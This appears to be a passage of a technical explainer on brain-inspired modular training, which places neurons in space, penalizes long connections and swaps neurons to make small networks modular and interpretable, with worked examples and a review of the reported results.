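# Brain-inspired modular training: placing neurons in space and penalizing long connections

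## Modules, sparsity and what a connection costs

Brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT, trains artificial neural networks so that people can see how they are organized. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023). Neurons in an ordinary network have no location. BIMT gives each one a position in space, penalizes connections more the longer they are, and periodically swaps two neurons' positions if that shortens the wiring. On small problems, the resulting networks appear to divide into separate modules. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activity what it computes.

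### How a network computes and learns

Most of the networks in the BIMT papers are multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers of neurons, and a neuron is just a place that holds a number. The numbers in the bottom layer are the input, those in the top layer are the output, and the layers in between are "hidden". To get the number for a neuron in one layer, the computer multiplies every number in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. For a whole layer at once this is

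h′ = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the list of numbers in the layer below, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and σ the activation function. Liu and his co-authors mostly use a curve with the name SiLU, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which stays near zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. Without some such curve the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula, however many layers it had.

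The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, such as the average squared difference between its predictions and the right answers. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Thousands of these steps produce a network that does its task, but nearly every neuron in it tends to have some connection to every neuron in the next layer. Two neighboring layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 weights between them, and a person can learn very little from a plot of them all.

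One standard remedy is the L1 penalty, which adds to the loss the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty's strength. It drives many weights to zero because it pulls equally hard on large and small weights. Suppose the task alone would settle a weight at 0.8, the loss rises by half the squared distance from that value, and λ is 0.1. The penalty moves the weight down to 0.7. Under the same conditions, a weight that the task would have settled at 0.05 goes to zero, because any other value would add more to the penalty than it takes off the task loss. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small but nonzero weights.

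In practice, some tiny weights remain even with an L1 penalty, and pruning removes them. The journal version, *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), describes the usual procedure, which is to sort all the weights and biases by magnitude, set those below a chosen threshold to zero, count what is left, and measure the loss again on fresh data. Repeating this for many thresholds gives a curve of how the loss changes as more of the network is removed.

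A sparse network has few connections, but it isn't necessarily modular. If you delete nine tenths of a wide network's connections at random, the rest will still form a single connected network. Modularity depends on whether the remaining connections fall into groups.

### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output, and leave out the biases. The left hidden neuron has a weight of 3 from x₁ and a weight of 2 to the output. The right one has a weight of −1 from x₂ and a weight of 5 to the output. The network computes

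2σ(3x₁) + 5σ(−x₂)

and its L1 penalty, before multiplication by λ, is 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 11. Now exchange the two hidden neurons and let each keep its own weights. The network computes 5σ(−x₂) + 2σ(3x₁), which is the same sum in a different order, and the penalty is still 11.

This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for any hidden layer whose neurons all use the same activation function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), credits the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all with the same outputs, loss and L1 penalty, so training has no reason to favor any of them. A neuron's position in a diagram of an ordinary network is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random initialization.

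Position matters in a brain because neurons signal to one another along axons, which must span the distance between them. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) note that axons take up space, use energy for maintenance and signaling, need machinery to guide them to their targets as the brain grows, and delay and weaken signals. Adding axons also pushes neurons further apart, which makes all the other connections longer and slower. They roughly estimate that at most about ten thousand neurons can all connect to one another with delays of around a millisecond. If all ten billion or so neurons of the human neocortex were connected to one another, signals would take seconds to arrive. With dense wiring nearby and a single long connection per neuron, the long-distance delay falls to about 20 milliseconds.

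A penalty of this kind breaks the tie between the two orderings above. If x₁ and the left hidden neuron are at the left edge of a page one unit wide, x₂ and the right hidden neuron are at the right edge, and the output is halfway between, both input connections at first run straight up. After the exchange, both cross the page, and the total of weight size times sideways distance rises by 3 + 1 = 4, although the function is the same. Weight times distance only approximates the resources a real axon requires. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* uses the same product and notes that the exact biological requirement is still unresolved.

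This contrast led Liu and colleagues to the conjecture behind their method. They suggest that brains are highly modular and ordinary artificial networks much less so because the artificial ones have a symmetry that brains lack, in that neither the loss nor the popular penalties change when neurons swap positions. The journal version adds the evolutionary argument that modular brains had a survival advantage because they reacted faster when they handled a function within one small area, whereas a modular artificial network need not have a lower loss than a non-modular one.

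Experiments in 1992 and 2013 had already explored the idea that short connections favor modules. Wiring is only one candidate explanation for modular brains. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* lists several others: modules allow specialized processing, evolution can alter one module without disrupting the rest, and damage to one tends not to spread. Any of these could favor modules even if axons required no resources.

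### Three meanings of "modular"

The conjecture is hard to assess until one says what "modular" means, and researchers use the word for at least three things.

Structural modularity depends only on wiring. A network has it if its neurons form groups with dense connections within them and few between them. Functional modularity means that different groups serve different subtasks. Researchers can judge this from the neurons' activity or, better, from ablation, which means setting neurons or weights to zero and seeing what the network can no longer do. The strictest test is a double dissociation, in which removing one group impairs the first task but not the second, and removing the other group does the reverse. Anatomical modularity also requires neurons that share a function to sit close together. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) distinguished functional from anatomical modularity in *Growing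 Brains*, which applied BIMT to recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another over time.

A network can have a modular structure without much specialization of function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks out of two blocks of 25 neurons, densely wired inside and sparsely wired between. Each block received a picture of one handwritten digit. The right answer was always one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd, both even or one of each. The blocks specialized only weakly even with about a tenth of the possible connections between them in place, although the task seems to suit a division of labor, since each block could read its own digit and pass the other a single bit, odd or even. Three separate measures, one of them based on ablation, showed this weak specialization.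 Specialization rose sharply only as the number of connections between the blocks approached zero.

These distinctions also reveal a gap in the conjecture. *Growing Brains* argues that permutation symmetry explains why ordinary networks lack anatomical modularity. Shuffling the hidden neurons does not change the training loss, so nothing in training pushes neurons with a common function to end up side by side. This seems right for anatomical modularity, but structural modularity survives any shuffle, because two disconnected groups of neurons remain disconnected however their neurons are arranged. Permutation symmetry alone therefore cannot explain why ordinary networks lack structural modules. A length penalty may still produce them by penalizing connections between distant groups once the groups have settled in different places, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

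### A score for structure

The BIMT paper measures structural modularity with a score, usually written Q, that the physicist Mark Newman developed with Michelle Girvan. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* explains that a good division of a network has fewer connections between its groups than chance would give. Having few connections between groups is not enough, because putting every neuron into one group leaves none.

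Call the total weight of all connections L. For each group s, let lₛ be the weight of the connections inside the group, and let dₛ be the weight attached to its neurons, added up neuron by neuron, so that an internal connection counts twice, once at each end. Then

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

The first term is the share of connection weight that lies inside the group. The second is the share expected if every connection were cut in the middle and the loose ends rejoined at random. A fraction dₛ/2L of the ends belong to the group, so the chance that both ends of a new connection land in it is (dₛ/2L)². Newman first defined the score for connections that are either present or absent. In *Analysis of weighted networks* he showed that the formula also works for connections of varying strength, as long as no weight is negative, so applying it to a neural network requires taking the absolute values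 of its weights first.

If a network consists of two equal groups with no connection between them, each group has half the weight, so lₛ/L = 1/2, and half of the ends, so the chance term is (1/2)² = 1/4. Each group contributes 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and Q = 0.5. If the same network is treated as a single group, both terms are 1 and Q = 0. The BIMT paper used the NetworkX software package, whose documentation for the *modularity* function gives an intermediate example of two triangles joined by one connection. Three of the seven connections lie inside each triangle, and each triangle has half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36.

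For n groups, Q is at most 1 − 1/n. The shares of weight inside the groups add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if no connections run between groups. The chance term subtracted from this total is the sum of the squares of the groups' fractions of ends. Because these n fractions add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n when the fractions are equal. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate the same value directly for n equal, disconnected groups.

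This limit affects how to interpret reported scores. A Q of 0.4 is four fifths of the maximum for two groups but less than half the maximum for ten. In Béna and Goodman's two-block networks, Q exceeds 0.4 when fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between the blocks exist, and they still found only weak specialization in that range.

A Q of 0.3 or more, which researchers often take as a sign of real groups, is too weak a test here. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that a value of Q is meaningful only when compared with the value for a random network of the same size, because a program that searches for the best division will find a high-scoring one by chance. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) repeats the warning and concludes that Q alone is not a reliable measure. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) reports that trees, networks that branch and never loop back,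 also score high on Q. A penalty that strips a network down to a few branching paths could therefore raise Q whether or not those paths do separate jobs. Q also does not depend on where neurons are placed, so BIMT's neuron swaps can change how the network looks when drawn, but they can affect Q only through the training that follows.

### Why anyone wants modules

If a large network consists of several small ones, it is easier to interpret because a researcher can study them one at a time. Béna and Goodman mention two other advantages that engineers have long valued: damage to one part does not disable the whole network, and the failed part is easier to find. Editing also depends on modularity. Someone who wants to remove a capability needs to know which weights to delete and what else will break. If the modules are real, deleting one should remove one function and little else.

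A network can have separable functions even if its wiring looks tangled. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on a set of cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of the tasks by ablation. In one type of network, removing the neurons that seemed specialized gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Removing combinations of neurons instead, meaning directions in the network's activity that span many neurons, raised the score to between 0.37 and 0.47. The two blocks of Béna and Goodman show that functions can also be mixed when the wiring is tidy.

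BIMT's main evidence is a set of connectivity graphs, one for each trained network, in which every weight is a line whose thickness shows its relative size. The paper identifies modules in these graphs that are visible to the naked eye. These modules could be real parts of the computation or a result of the sparsity, the choice of tasks or the way the network is drawn.

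## How the method places, penalizes and swaps neurons

Five settings control BIMT's length-weighted penalty and its swaps: the width of the layout (A), the gap between layers (y\*), the strength of the penalty (λ), the number of neurons considered for a swap (k) and the number of training steps between rounds of swaps (S).

### Positions and lengths

The method lays the network out on a plane, one layer above another. Neuron number j in layer i, which has nᵢ neurons, goes at

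x = A·j/nᵢ,  y = i·y\*

These positions are fixed slots, and a neuron can move only by swapping slots with another neuron in its layer. This formula puts the neuron in a single-neuron layer at the right edge of the page, so a programmer who wants it in the middle has to shift the slots.

The length of a connection is its horizontal distance plus the gap between the layers:

d = |x − x′| + y\*

This is the distance a taxi would drive on a grid of streets. The experiments use this distance, although a straight-line distance would also work.

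The preprint of *Seeing Is Believing* gives the length of a connection as A|x − x′| + y\*, and the journal version gives it as |x − x′| + y\*. The positions already run from 0 to A, so the preprint's formula applies A twice unless its x runs from 0 to 1. With A = 2 and y\* = 0.1, the journal formula gives lengths from 0.1 for a vertical connection to about 2.1 for one that crosses the whole page, a ratio of 21. The preprint's formula, taken literally, gives a ratio of 41. The journal formula is safer to program because it fits the paper's definition of the positions.

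Raising y\* to 0.5 with A still at 2 gives lengths from 0.5 to about 2.5, so the longest connection is penalized only about 5 times as heavily as the shortest. This factor depends on the ratio of A to y\*. Doubling both and halving λ leaves the penalty unchanged, so, as the paper notes, one could fix y\* at 1 and adjust only A and λ.

A very small gap between layers almost removes the penalty on vertical connections, and the penalty can become too small. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted BIMT to networks that learn by trial and error to steer an agent through small grid worlds. In their layout, straight-line distances between neurons in neighboring layers run from 1 to about 1.41, and they subtract a constant from every distance before applying the penalty. They settled on 0.95, which makes the penalty on the longest connection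 roughly nine times that on the shortest. When they subtracted 1, vertical connections had no penalty and the networks kept many of them. The resulting modules were well separated in their wiring but matched poorly with the groups of neurons that were active together.

### The penalty

The connection cost of the weights is the sum, over every weight in the network, of its absolute value times its length. Biases have no length, so BIMT charges them as if they were vertical connections:

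ℓʷ = Σ d·|w|,  ℓᵇ = Σ y\*·|b|

Training then minimizes

ℓ = ℓᵖʳᵉᵈ + λ(ℓʷ + ℓᵇ)

where ℓᵖʳᵉᵈ is the usual prediction loss. Since d is the sum of two distances, the cost of each weight also splits in two, into y\*·|w| and |x − x′|·|w|. The first part is a plain L1 penalty multiplied by y\*. Only the second depends on where the neurons are. If A = 0, all horizontal distances vanish and BIMT reduces to ordinary L1 training. The recurrent version by Liu and colleagues writes these two parts as separate terms.

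On each training step, the penalty pulls a weight toward zero with a force of λd, which grows with the connection's length d. In the earlier example, the loss rises by half the squared distance between the weight and the value it would reach without the penalty. With λ = 0.01, A = 2 and y\* = 0.1, the penalty lowers the final value of a vertical weight by 0.001 and that of the longest weight by 0.021. A weight that would reach 0.02 without the penalty therefore stays above zero if its connection is vertical but goes to zero if its connection is the longest.

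Soligo and colleagues also changed the form of the penalty. For connections of equal length, L1 penalizes two weights of size 1 as much as one weight of size 2, so it doesn't in itself favor fewer connections. They replaced each weight's L1 penalty with the logarithm of one plus that penalty. With a length factor of 1, the two small weights then add 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) to the total penalty, while the single large one adds ln 3 (about 1.10). In their tests, the logarithm produced better-separated modules than L1 at the same level of performance.

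The strength λ changes during training. *Seeing Is Believing* uses three groups of settings. The first is for fitting formulas and separating two interlocking crescents of points. The second is for addition with remainders and composing permutations. The third is for a small transformer and images of handwritten digits.

| Tasks | A | y\* | k | S | Training steps | λ in successive phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
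| Formulas, crescents | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 200 | 5,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Modular addition, permutations | 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 200 | 5,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 0.1, 1, 0.1 |
| Transformer, digits | 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 200 | four phases of 10,000 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 |

In the first two groups, the network can learn the task under a weak penalty before the strong phase removes most of its connections. The last phase probably helps the network recover, since a weaker penalty lets the remaining connections, which had shrunk, grow back while still holding the rest near zero. Soligo and colleagues turn the penalty off entirely at the end, after permanently deleting the smallest weights. They point out that without this deletion, all the weights could grow back and the modules would be lost.

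The digit experiment probably didn't use the penalty formula exactly as printed, so its λ values need some care. The experiment ends with λ = 0.3 and y\* = 0.5, so every unit of weight adds at least 0.15 to the loss. A network with all its weights at zero has no penalty, and its squared error is at most 1 per image if the target is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. Any network with a total weight above about 7 would then have a higher loss than the zero-weight network. Yet the trained network gets 98% of digits right and has 38 first-layer neurons with large weights. Averaging the penalty over the weights instead of summing it would explain this result. An implementation that uses the printed sum will probably need a much smaller λ for that task.

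### A round of swaps

Every S steps, training pauses and BIMT goes through the layers one at a time. In each layer it does the following:

1. Score each neuron by adding up the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Take the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. For the first of these, work out what ℓʷ would be if it traded places with each of the other neurons in the layer.
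4. Make the trade that lowers ℓʷ the most. If no trade lowers it, leave the neuron where it is.
5. Do the same for the remaining candidates.

The score works as a shortcut because neurons with large weights account for most of the connection cost, so moving them reduces that cost the most. A neuron with a low score can move only by swapping with one that has a high score. In the pseudocode that Soligo and colleagues published for this step, the program recalculates the starting cost for each candidate, so each decision reflects the earlier swaps.

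In a program, trading neurons a and b means exchanging rows a and b in the table of weights below them, the two entries in the list of biases, and columns a and b in the table of weights above. There is no need to recompute the whole cost for each possible trade. If p is a neuron in a neighboring layer, its connections to a and b change the cost by

(|wₚₐ| − |wₚᵦ|) · (|xₚ − xᵦ| − |xₚ − xₐ|)

where wₚₐ and wₚᵦ are its weights to or from a and b. (The subscript β stands for b.) Adding this up over all the neurons in the layers directly above and below gives the total change. The gap y\* cancels out.

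A round still takes time, because with n neurons in each of L layers, the program tries about nkL swaps. For three layers of 100 neurons and k = 30, that is 9,000 swaps, far fewer than the number of possible orderings of even one such layer. With a round every S = 200 steps, a run of 20,000 steps has about 100 rounds. In the networks of Soligo and colleagues, the penalty and the swaps together added 17% to training time, most of it from the penalty.

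Unless the paper says otherwise, inputs can also swap places with other inputs, and outputs with other outputs. Inputs have no incoming weights and outputs have no outgoing ones, so their scores use only the weights they have. The program must also record the new order, or it will feed the data to the wrong neurons. BIMT, rather than the experimenter, therefore chooses the order of the inputs in a finished connectivity graph. In the grid worlds of Soligo and colleagues, for instance, the inputs for horizontal position ended up lined up with the outputs for horizontal movement. Swapping puts related inputs next to each other, which makes a separation between groups easier to see but doesn't create it.

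### A swap worked by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. In each layer, one neuron is at horizontal position 0 and the other at 1, and the layers are 0.1 apart. (For A = 2, the formula above gives positions 1 and 2, which have the same spacing.) The left input connects only to the right hidden neuron, which connects only to the left output. The right input connects only to the left hidden neuron, which connects only to the right output. All four weights have size 1.

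Each connection crosses from one side to the other, so its length is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the connection cost is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. If the two hidden neurons swap places and keep their weights, all four connections become vertical, each with length 0.1, and the connection cost falls to 0.4. The plain L1 penalty stays at 4, and the network computes the same function. The formula for a swap gives the same result, since each of the four neighboring neurons contributes −1 and 4.4 − 4 = 0.4.

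Gradient descent is unlikely to find this layout by itself, even though the layout has a lower penalty. It would have to build new vertical connections while dismantling the crossing ones, and the first steps would raise the penalty. A vertical route from the left input to the left output needs two new weights, and its strength is roughly their product. Two weights of 0.01 add 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the penalty, but they form a route with a strength of only 0.0001. The crossing route can shrink by only that much, which lowers the penalty by about 0.00011. The penalty therefore pushes both new weights back to zero.

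The new weights would also interfere with the task. The left hidden neuron already carries the right input's signal to the right output, so any signal from the left input would leak into that output too. Halfway through a gradual exchange, both hidden neurons would carry mixtures of the two inputs, and because the activation function is curved, the outputs could not in general separate them. The crossed layout is thus a local minimum, meaning that every small change raises the loss. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in recurrent networks, where a network that starts out performing well with long connections would change little and keep them. A swap avoids the bad intermediate states by moving directly to the new layout.

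Swapping can also get stuck. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, and its inputs and outputs can't move. One route starts at the left input, goes up the right side through both hidden layers and returns to the left output. The other route is its mirror image. With weights of size 1, each crossing connection adds 1.1 to the penalty and each straight one adds 0.1, so the total is 2 × (1.1 + 0.1 + 1.1) = 4.6. A swap in either hidden layer straightens one connection of each route but makes another cross, so the penalty stays at 4.6. Swapping in both layers would lower it to 0.6, but BIMT never tries the second swap unless the first already helps. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* lists this among the method's limitations, since swapping one layer at a time cannot fix problems in the layout as a whole. In this small example, letting the inputs and outputs move would be enough to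 get unstuck.

Another way to avoid discrete swaps is to let gradient descent move the neurons. This wouldn't work with BIMT's original penalty, which would be lowest if every neuron had the same horizontal position, making all the sideways distances zero. Later methods avoid this in different ways. Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, set each weight to the inverse of the distance between its two neurons instead of training it separately. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) keeps a length-weighted penalty but applies it only to the weights, so the penalty doesn't move the neurons. It also divides all distances by their average, so that scaling the layout doesn't change the penalty. In LeWi, the method of *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026), two neurons in neighboring layers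 connect only if their learned positions are within a fixed radius of each other, and training moves them in and out of range.

BIMT swaps neurons during training, so its swaps affect the training that follows as well as the layout of the network. In *Interpretability 10A*, a tutorial for Liu's later software library pykan, the program swaps neurons after training, when a swap can only tidy the drawing, and then prunes the network.

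### What the optimizer remembers

BIMT trains with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that stores two running averages for every weight, and a swap has to move these too. One tracks the weight's recent gradients and sets the direction of its next step. The other tracks the squares of those gradients and sets the step's size, so weights with large recent gradients get proportionally smaller steps. Adam stores the averages by the weight's place in the table, so if a program exchanges only the weights, Adam updates each one using another weight's averages.

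*Seeing Is Believing* describes swapping neurons' weights and biases but doesn't mention moving Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares. Leaving those averages in place wouldn't change what the network computes at the moment of the swap, but it would disturb the training steps that follow. With Adam's usual settings, the error in the steps' direction fades within about 50 steps. The error in their size lasts much longer, because about 82% of the old average of squares remains when the next round of swaps comes 200 steps later. If a neuron with large gradients moves into the place of one that had almost none, its weights can take steps more than six times the normal size for a while. If a neuron with small gradients replaces one with large gradients, its weights barely change at first.

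In a long run the network would probably recover from most of this. The greater risk is to comparisons between versions of the method. The preprint compares full BIMT with L1 alone, L1 with the length-weighted penalty, and L1 with swaps. L1 with swaps needs two values of A, zero in the loss and a larger one for evaluating swaps, because with A at zero no swap would lower the penalty. If Adam's averages move with the neurons, swaps have no effect on training under a plain L1 penalty, and the program produces the same network it would have without them, with the neurons in a different order. If the averages don't move, L1 with swaps becomes a slightly different training procedure, and a difference between the two could come from the optimizer rather than from where the neurons are. Moving the averages too takes very little computation, and a careful implementation should do it.

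### Images and transformers

For images, *Seeing Is Believing* adds a dimension to the layout. Flattening a picture into a single row of pixels would put some neighboring pixels far apart, so each layer becomes a square grid, with the layers stacked in depth. A connection's length is the sum of its distances in the three directions. If the grid has sides of length 2 and the layers are 0.5 apart, the longest connection is penalized nine times as much as the shortest, compared with five times on a plane. The algorithm is otherwise the same, except that the input pixels can't trade places, because their positions are already meaningful. The method works in any space with a distance, but the user has to choose the space, which may require prior knowledge of the task, according to the journal version.

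Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to handle because more of their parts depend on one another's order. A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results back into it. BIMT applies the length-weighted penalty to every table of weights that multiplies such a list, including those that turn the input into numbers and the final numbers into an output. The penalty does not apply to operations without trainable weights.

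Swaps must leave the network's function unchanged, which rules out many swaps in a transformer. Attention layers, which move information between items in the sequence, contain separate units called heads. Each head turns the items into "queries" and "keys" and compares them by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Reordering a head's queries and keys in the same way doesn't change that sum, but moving a number to another head does. BIMT therefore allows swaps within a head, or between two whole heads in the same layer. The paper's transformer has only one head per layer, so its experiment doesn't test swapping whole heads.

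The residual stream constrains swaps more tightly. A layer adds its fifth number to the fifth number in the stream, so reordering the two separately would add results to the wrong entries. All the layers that read or write the stream therefore have to share one ordering, which in the paper's two-layer transformer covers 32 numbers. In a multilayer perceptron, each layer can be put in the best order given its neighbors. In the residual stream, a swap that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in several others, so it is worth making only if the total falls.

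The last change is to remove LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that shifts and rescales each list of numbers to have an average of zero and a standard size. LayerNorm works against sparsity. If 30 of the 32 numbers are zero and the other two are large and positive, subtracting the average makes all 30 nonzero. Rescaling also restores a signal's overall size after the penalty has shrunk it. The authors report that their two-layer transformer works fine without LayerNorm, and they leave a better solution to future work. Large transformers usually need LayerNorm or something similar to train stably, so BIMT would need such a solution before it could be applied to them.

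## What the trained networks show on formulas, simple classification and digits

The case for BIMT is that anyone can see the modules in the trained networks, that the modules match the known structure of the problem, and that so few weights remain that a person can write the networks out as formulas. *Seeing Is Believing* describes two levels of explanation. On the small scale, a connectivity graph shows which neurons matter and where the network calculates a given quantity. On the large scale, it shows whether modules work side by side or one after another.

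In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Seeing is Believing with MIT’s Ziming Liu*, Liu said that you can learn something useful from a BIMT network's graph even if you know nothing about the task. With other methods, such as probing (training a small extra model to find out what a network's neurons encode), Liu said researchers either have no idea where to look at first or have to understand the problem well enough to guess.

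### Formulas with known parts

The first tests used formulas, because their right structure could be decided in advance. Another aim was a tool that would at least reveal a formula's overall structure, since symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements, tends to either succeed or fail completely.

Each input is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and a formula gives the outputs. A multilayer perceptron is trained on these numbers without being given the formula. Each run takes less than a minute on a laptop.

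The first task tests independence:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄),  y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The first output, y₁, depends only on x₂ and x₄, and the second only on x₁ and x₃. Liu said they interleaved the inputs deliberately to test whether the swaps could sort them into the right groups. The swaps sorted them correctly, and the final graph shows two separate subnetworks side by side. The one for y₁ has only five active hidden neurons, three in the first layer and two in the second.

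A graph like this could mislead, because the lines for weak connections are too thin to see, and many such connections together might carry information between the two halves. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that he had checked this by setting the small weights to zero, and that the output did not change at all. If so, the network has modules that are separate in function as well as wiring, because deleting one half cannot affect the other's output when nothing connects them.

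The second task tests whether outputs can share features:

y₁ = x₁²,  y₂ = x₁² + x₂²,  y₃ = x₁² + x₂² + x₃²

The efficient solution is to calculate each square once and reuse it. In the trained network, exactly three neurons are active in the second hidden layer, one for each square. The modules correspond to intermediate results rather than outputs, so deleting the part that calculates x₁² should damage all three outputs, while deleting the part for x₃² should damage only y₃.

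The third task tests composition, meaning that one calculation feeds into another:

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

The natural way to calculate the distance between two points on a plane is to find the sum of the squared coordinate differences, I, and then take its square root. In the network trained on this formula, one hidden layer has a single active neuron. Its value correlates highly with I, and a plot of the network's output against the neuron's value looks like a square root curve.

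Part of this match is automatic, because all the information about the inputs has to pass through that one neuron. The output can be accurate only if the neuron's value determines the distance, and any value that determines the distance also determines I. It is more interesting that training narrowed a whole layer to one neuron, and did so before the square root rather than after it. The network has two clear stages in sequence, which is a weaker kind of modularity than two subnetworks that can work without each other.

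### Reading a square from the weights

So few weights remain in these networks that the authors could write out the calculations by hand. In the independence network, according to the appendix of *Seeing Is Believing*, the part that squares x₂ comes to

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

where σ is again the SiLU curve. At x = 1, σ(1.53) = 1.53/(1 + e⁻¹·⁵³), or about 1.258. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 2.31, and subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.98, close to the right answer of 1. The same calculation at other points gives:

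| x | x² | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.37 |

The approximation works because SiLU is the sum of a straight line and a symmetric bowl:

σ(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2)

Near zero, the second part is close to z²/4, so 1.84σ(1.53x) is the sum of a linear part, 1.41x, and a curved part that is close to 1.08x² when x is small. Adding −1.33x leaves only 0.08x of the linear part, which makes the approximation higher at 1 than at −1. A multilayer perceptron has no direct connection from input to output, so neurons must also produce the −1.33x, using a range where their activation curve is almost straight.

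Liu described the same cancellation in the interview. A single neuron could produce a square by itself, because SiLU dips to a minimum and any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its minimum. But the random starting weights rarely put a neuron there. What happens in practice is that two neurons have linear parts that cancel and squared parts that add up. The feature-sharing network has this form:

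x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)]

It gives 0.98 at x = 1, 0.97 at −1 and 0.24 at 0.5, so it is more accurate and more symmetric than the first version.

These expressions describe what the network calculates, but they are not the formulas that generated the data. Both versions are accurate only between −1 and 1. Further out, SiLU is nearly straight, so the first version gives 4.37 at x = 3, less than half the correct value of 9. Liu had not tested the networks outside the training range and expected them to fail there. A scientist who didn't already suspect a square would struggle to recognize one in −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x) without plotting it. The graph is more useful for showing the overall structure, such as which inputs belong together and how many intermediate quantities there are.

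Some of the other expressions fit less well. The appendix labels one of them sin(x), but it approximates sin(πx), the function in the task. It gives 1.05 at x = 0.5, where the correct value is 1, and 0.30 at x = 1, where the correct value is 0. Its mean squared error over the range is about 0.016, or 0.008 averaged over the network's two outputs. The paper reports a loss of 0.0074 for this task, so the sine probably accounts for most of the network's error. The expression for the square root in the distance task gives 0.80 at the bottom of its stated range, where the correct value is 0. Errors of that size would produce a far higher loss than the paper reports, so the expression is probably misprinted.

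### Two crescents of points

The other networks are sparse, but it is much less clear that they contain modules. The paper's values of Newman's Q are consistent with this, since they are higher for all three formulas than for the crescents, the transformer or the digits.

In the "two moon" problem, points on a plane form two interlocking crescents, and a network has to tell from a point's two coordinates which crescent it belongs to. The BIMT network classifies every point correctly with only six useful hidden neurons. The paper divides its training into three phases. In the first 1,000 steps, the network mainly fits the data. From step 1,000 to step 3,000, it loses connections evenly, and both outputs (one per crescent) keep some. After that, the second output loses all its useful connections.

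Losing them does no harm, because the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs. If one output stays fixed, the other can determine the answer by rising above or falling below it. Liu said this solution, which is easy to see in the connectivity graph, surprised him.

The authors then set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the classes. Removing any one of them can cause wrong classifications. This is evidence that the network is sparse, but not that it has modules. A double dissociation would require separate subtasks, and this problem has no obvious ones. Liu similarly told The Cognitive Revolution that he guessed the whole network was a single module. He added that its graph looks completely different if training starts from another random seed, which he took as a further sign that it has no consistent modular structure.

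### A slope from one example

The transformer experiment concerns in-context learning, in which a network learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input sequence contains a number x₁, the value y₁ = w·x₁, and a new number x. The slope w differs between sequences, and the network has to predict w·x, which equals (y₁/x₁)·x.

This formula breaks down when x₁ is zero, so *Seeing Is Believing* keeps x₁ away from zero. Its appendix gives the range of x₁ and x as 1 to 3. The main text gives that range for w instead, which would not rule out x₁ = 0.

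After training, the two-layer transformer predicts well with few active neurons. Several neurons late in its residual stream correlate with w, but none determines it alone. Neurons 8 and 9 together carry information about w, as do neurons 11 and 19, and both relationships are nonlinear. The authors contrast this with earlier work by Akyürek and colleagues, who found that transformers encode w linearly, so that a weighted sum of neurons gives its value. In that work, the authors say, the information was hard to locate in the network. With BIMT, the graph immediately narrows the search to a few neurons.

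This is useful for finding candidates, but it is weak evidence that the network calculates w. The ratio of the inputs x₁ and y₁ also determines w, though neither input does alone, so a pair of neurons that merely passed them on would also encode w nonlinearly. A stronger test would be to change the values of neurons 8 and 9 and see whether the prediction changes as it would for a different slope.

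The authors also trained a version with x₁ and x between −1 and 1, so that x₁ could be close to zero. It predicted well when x₁ was far from zero and poorly when x₁ was close to zero, as the formula would suggest. Liu thinks this network, like the one for the crescents, is probably a single module, because he could not think of any subtasks. He also suspects that the shared ordering of the residual stream makes transformers less local.

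### Handwritten digits

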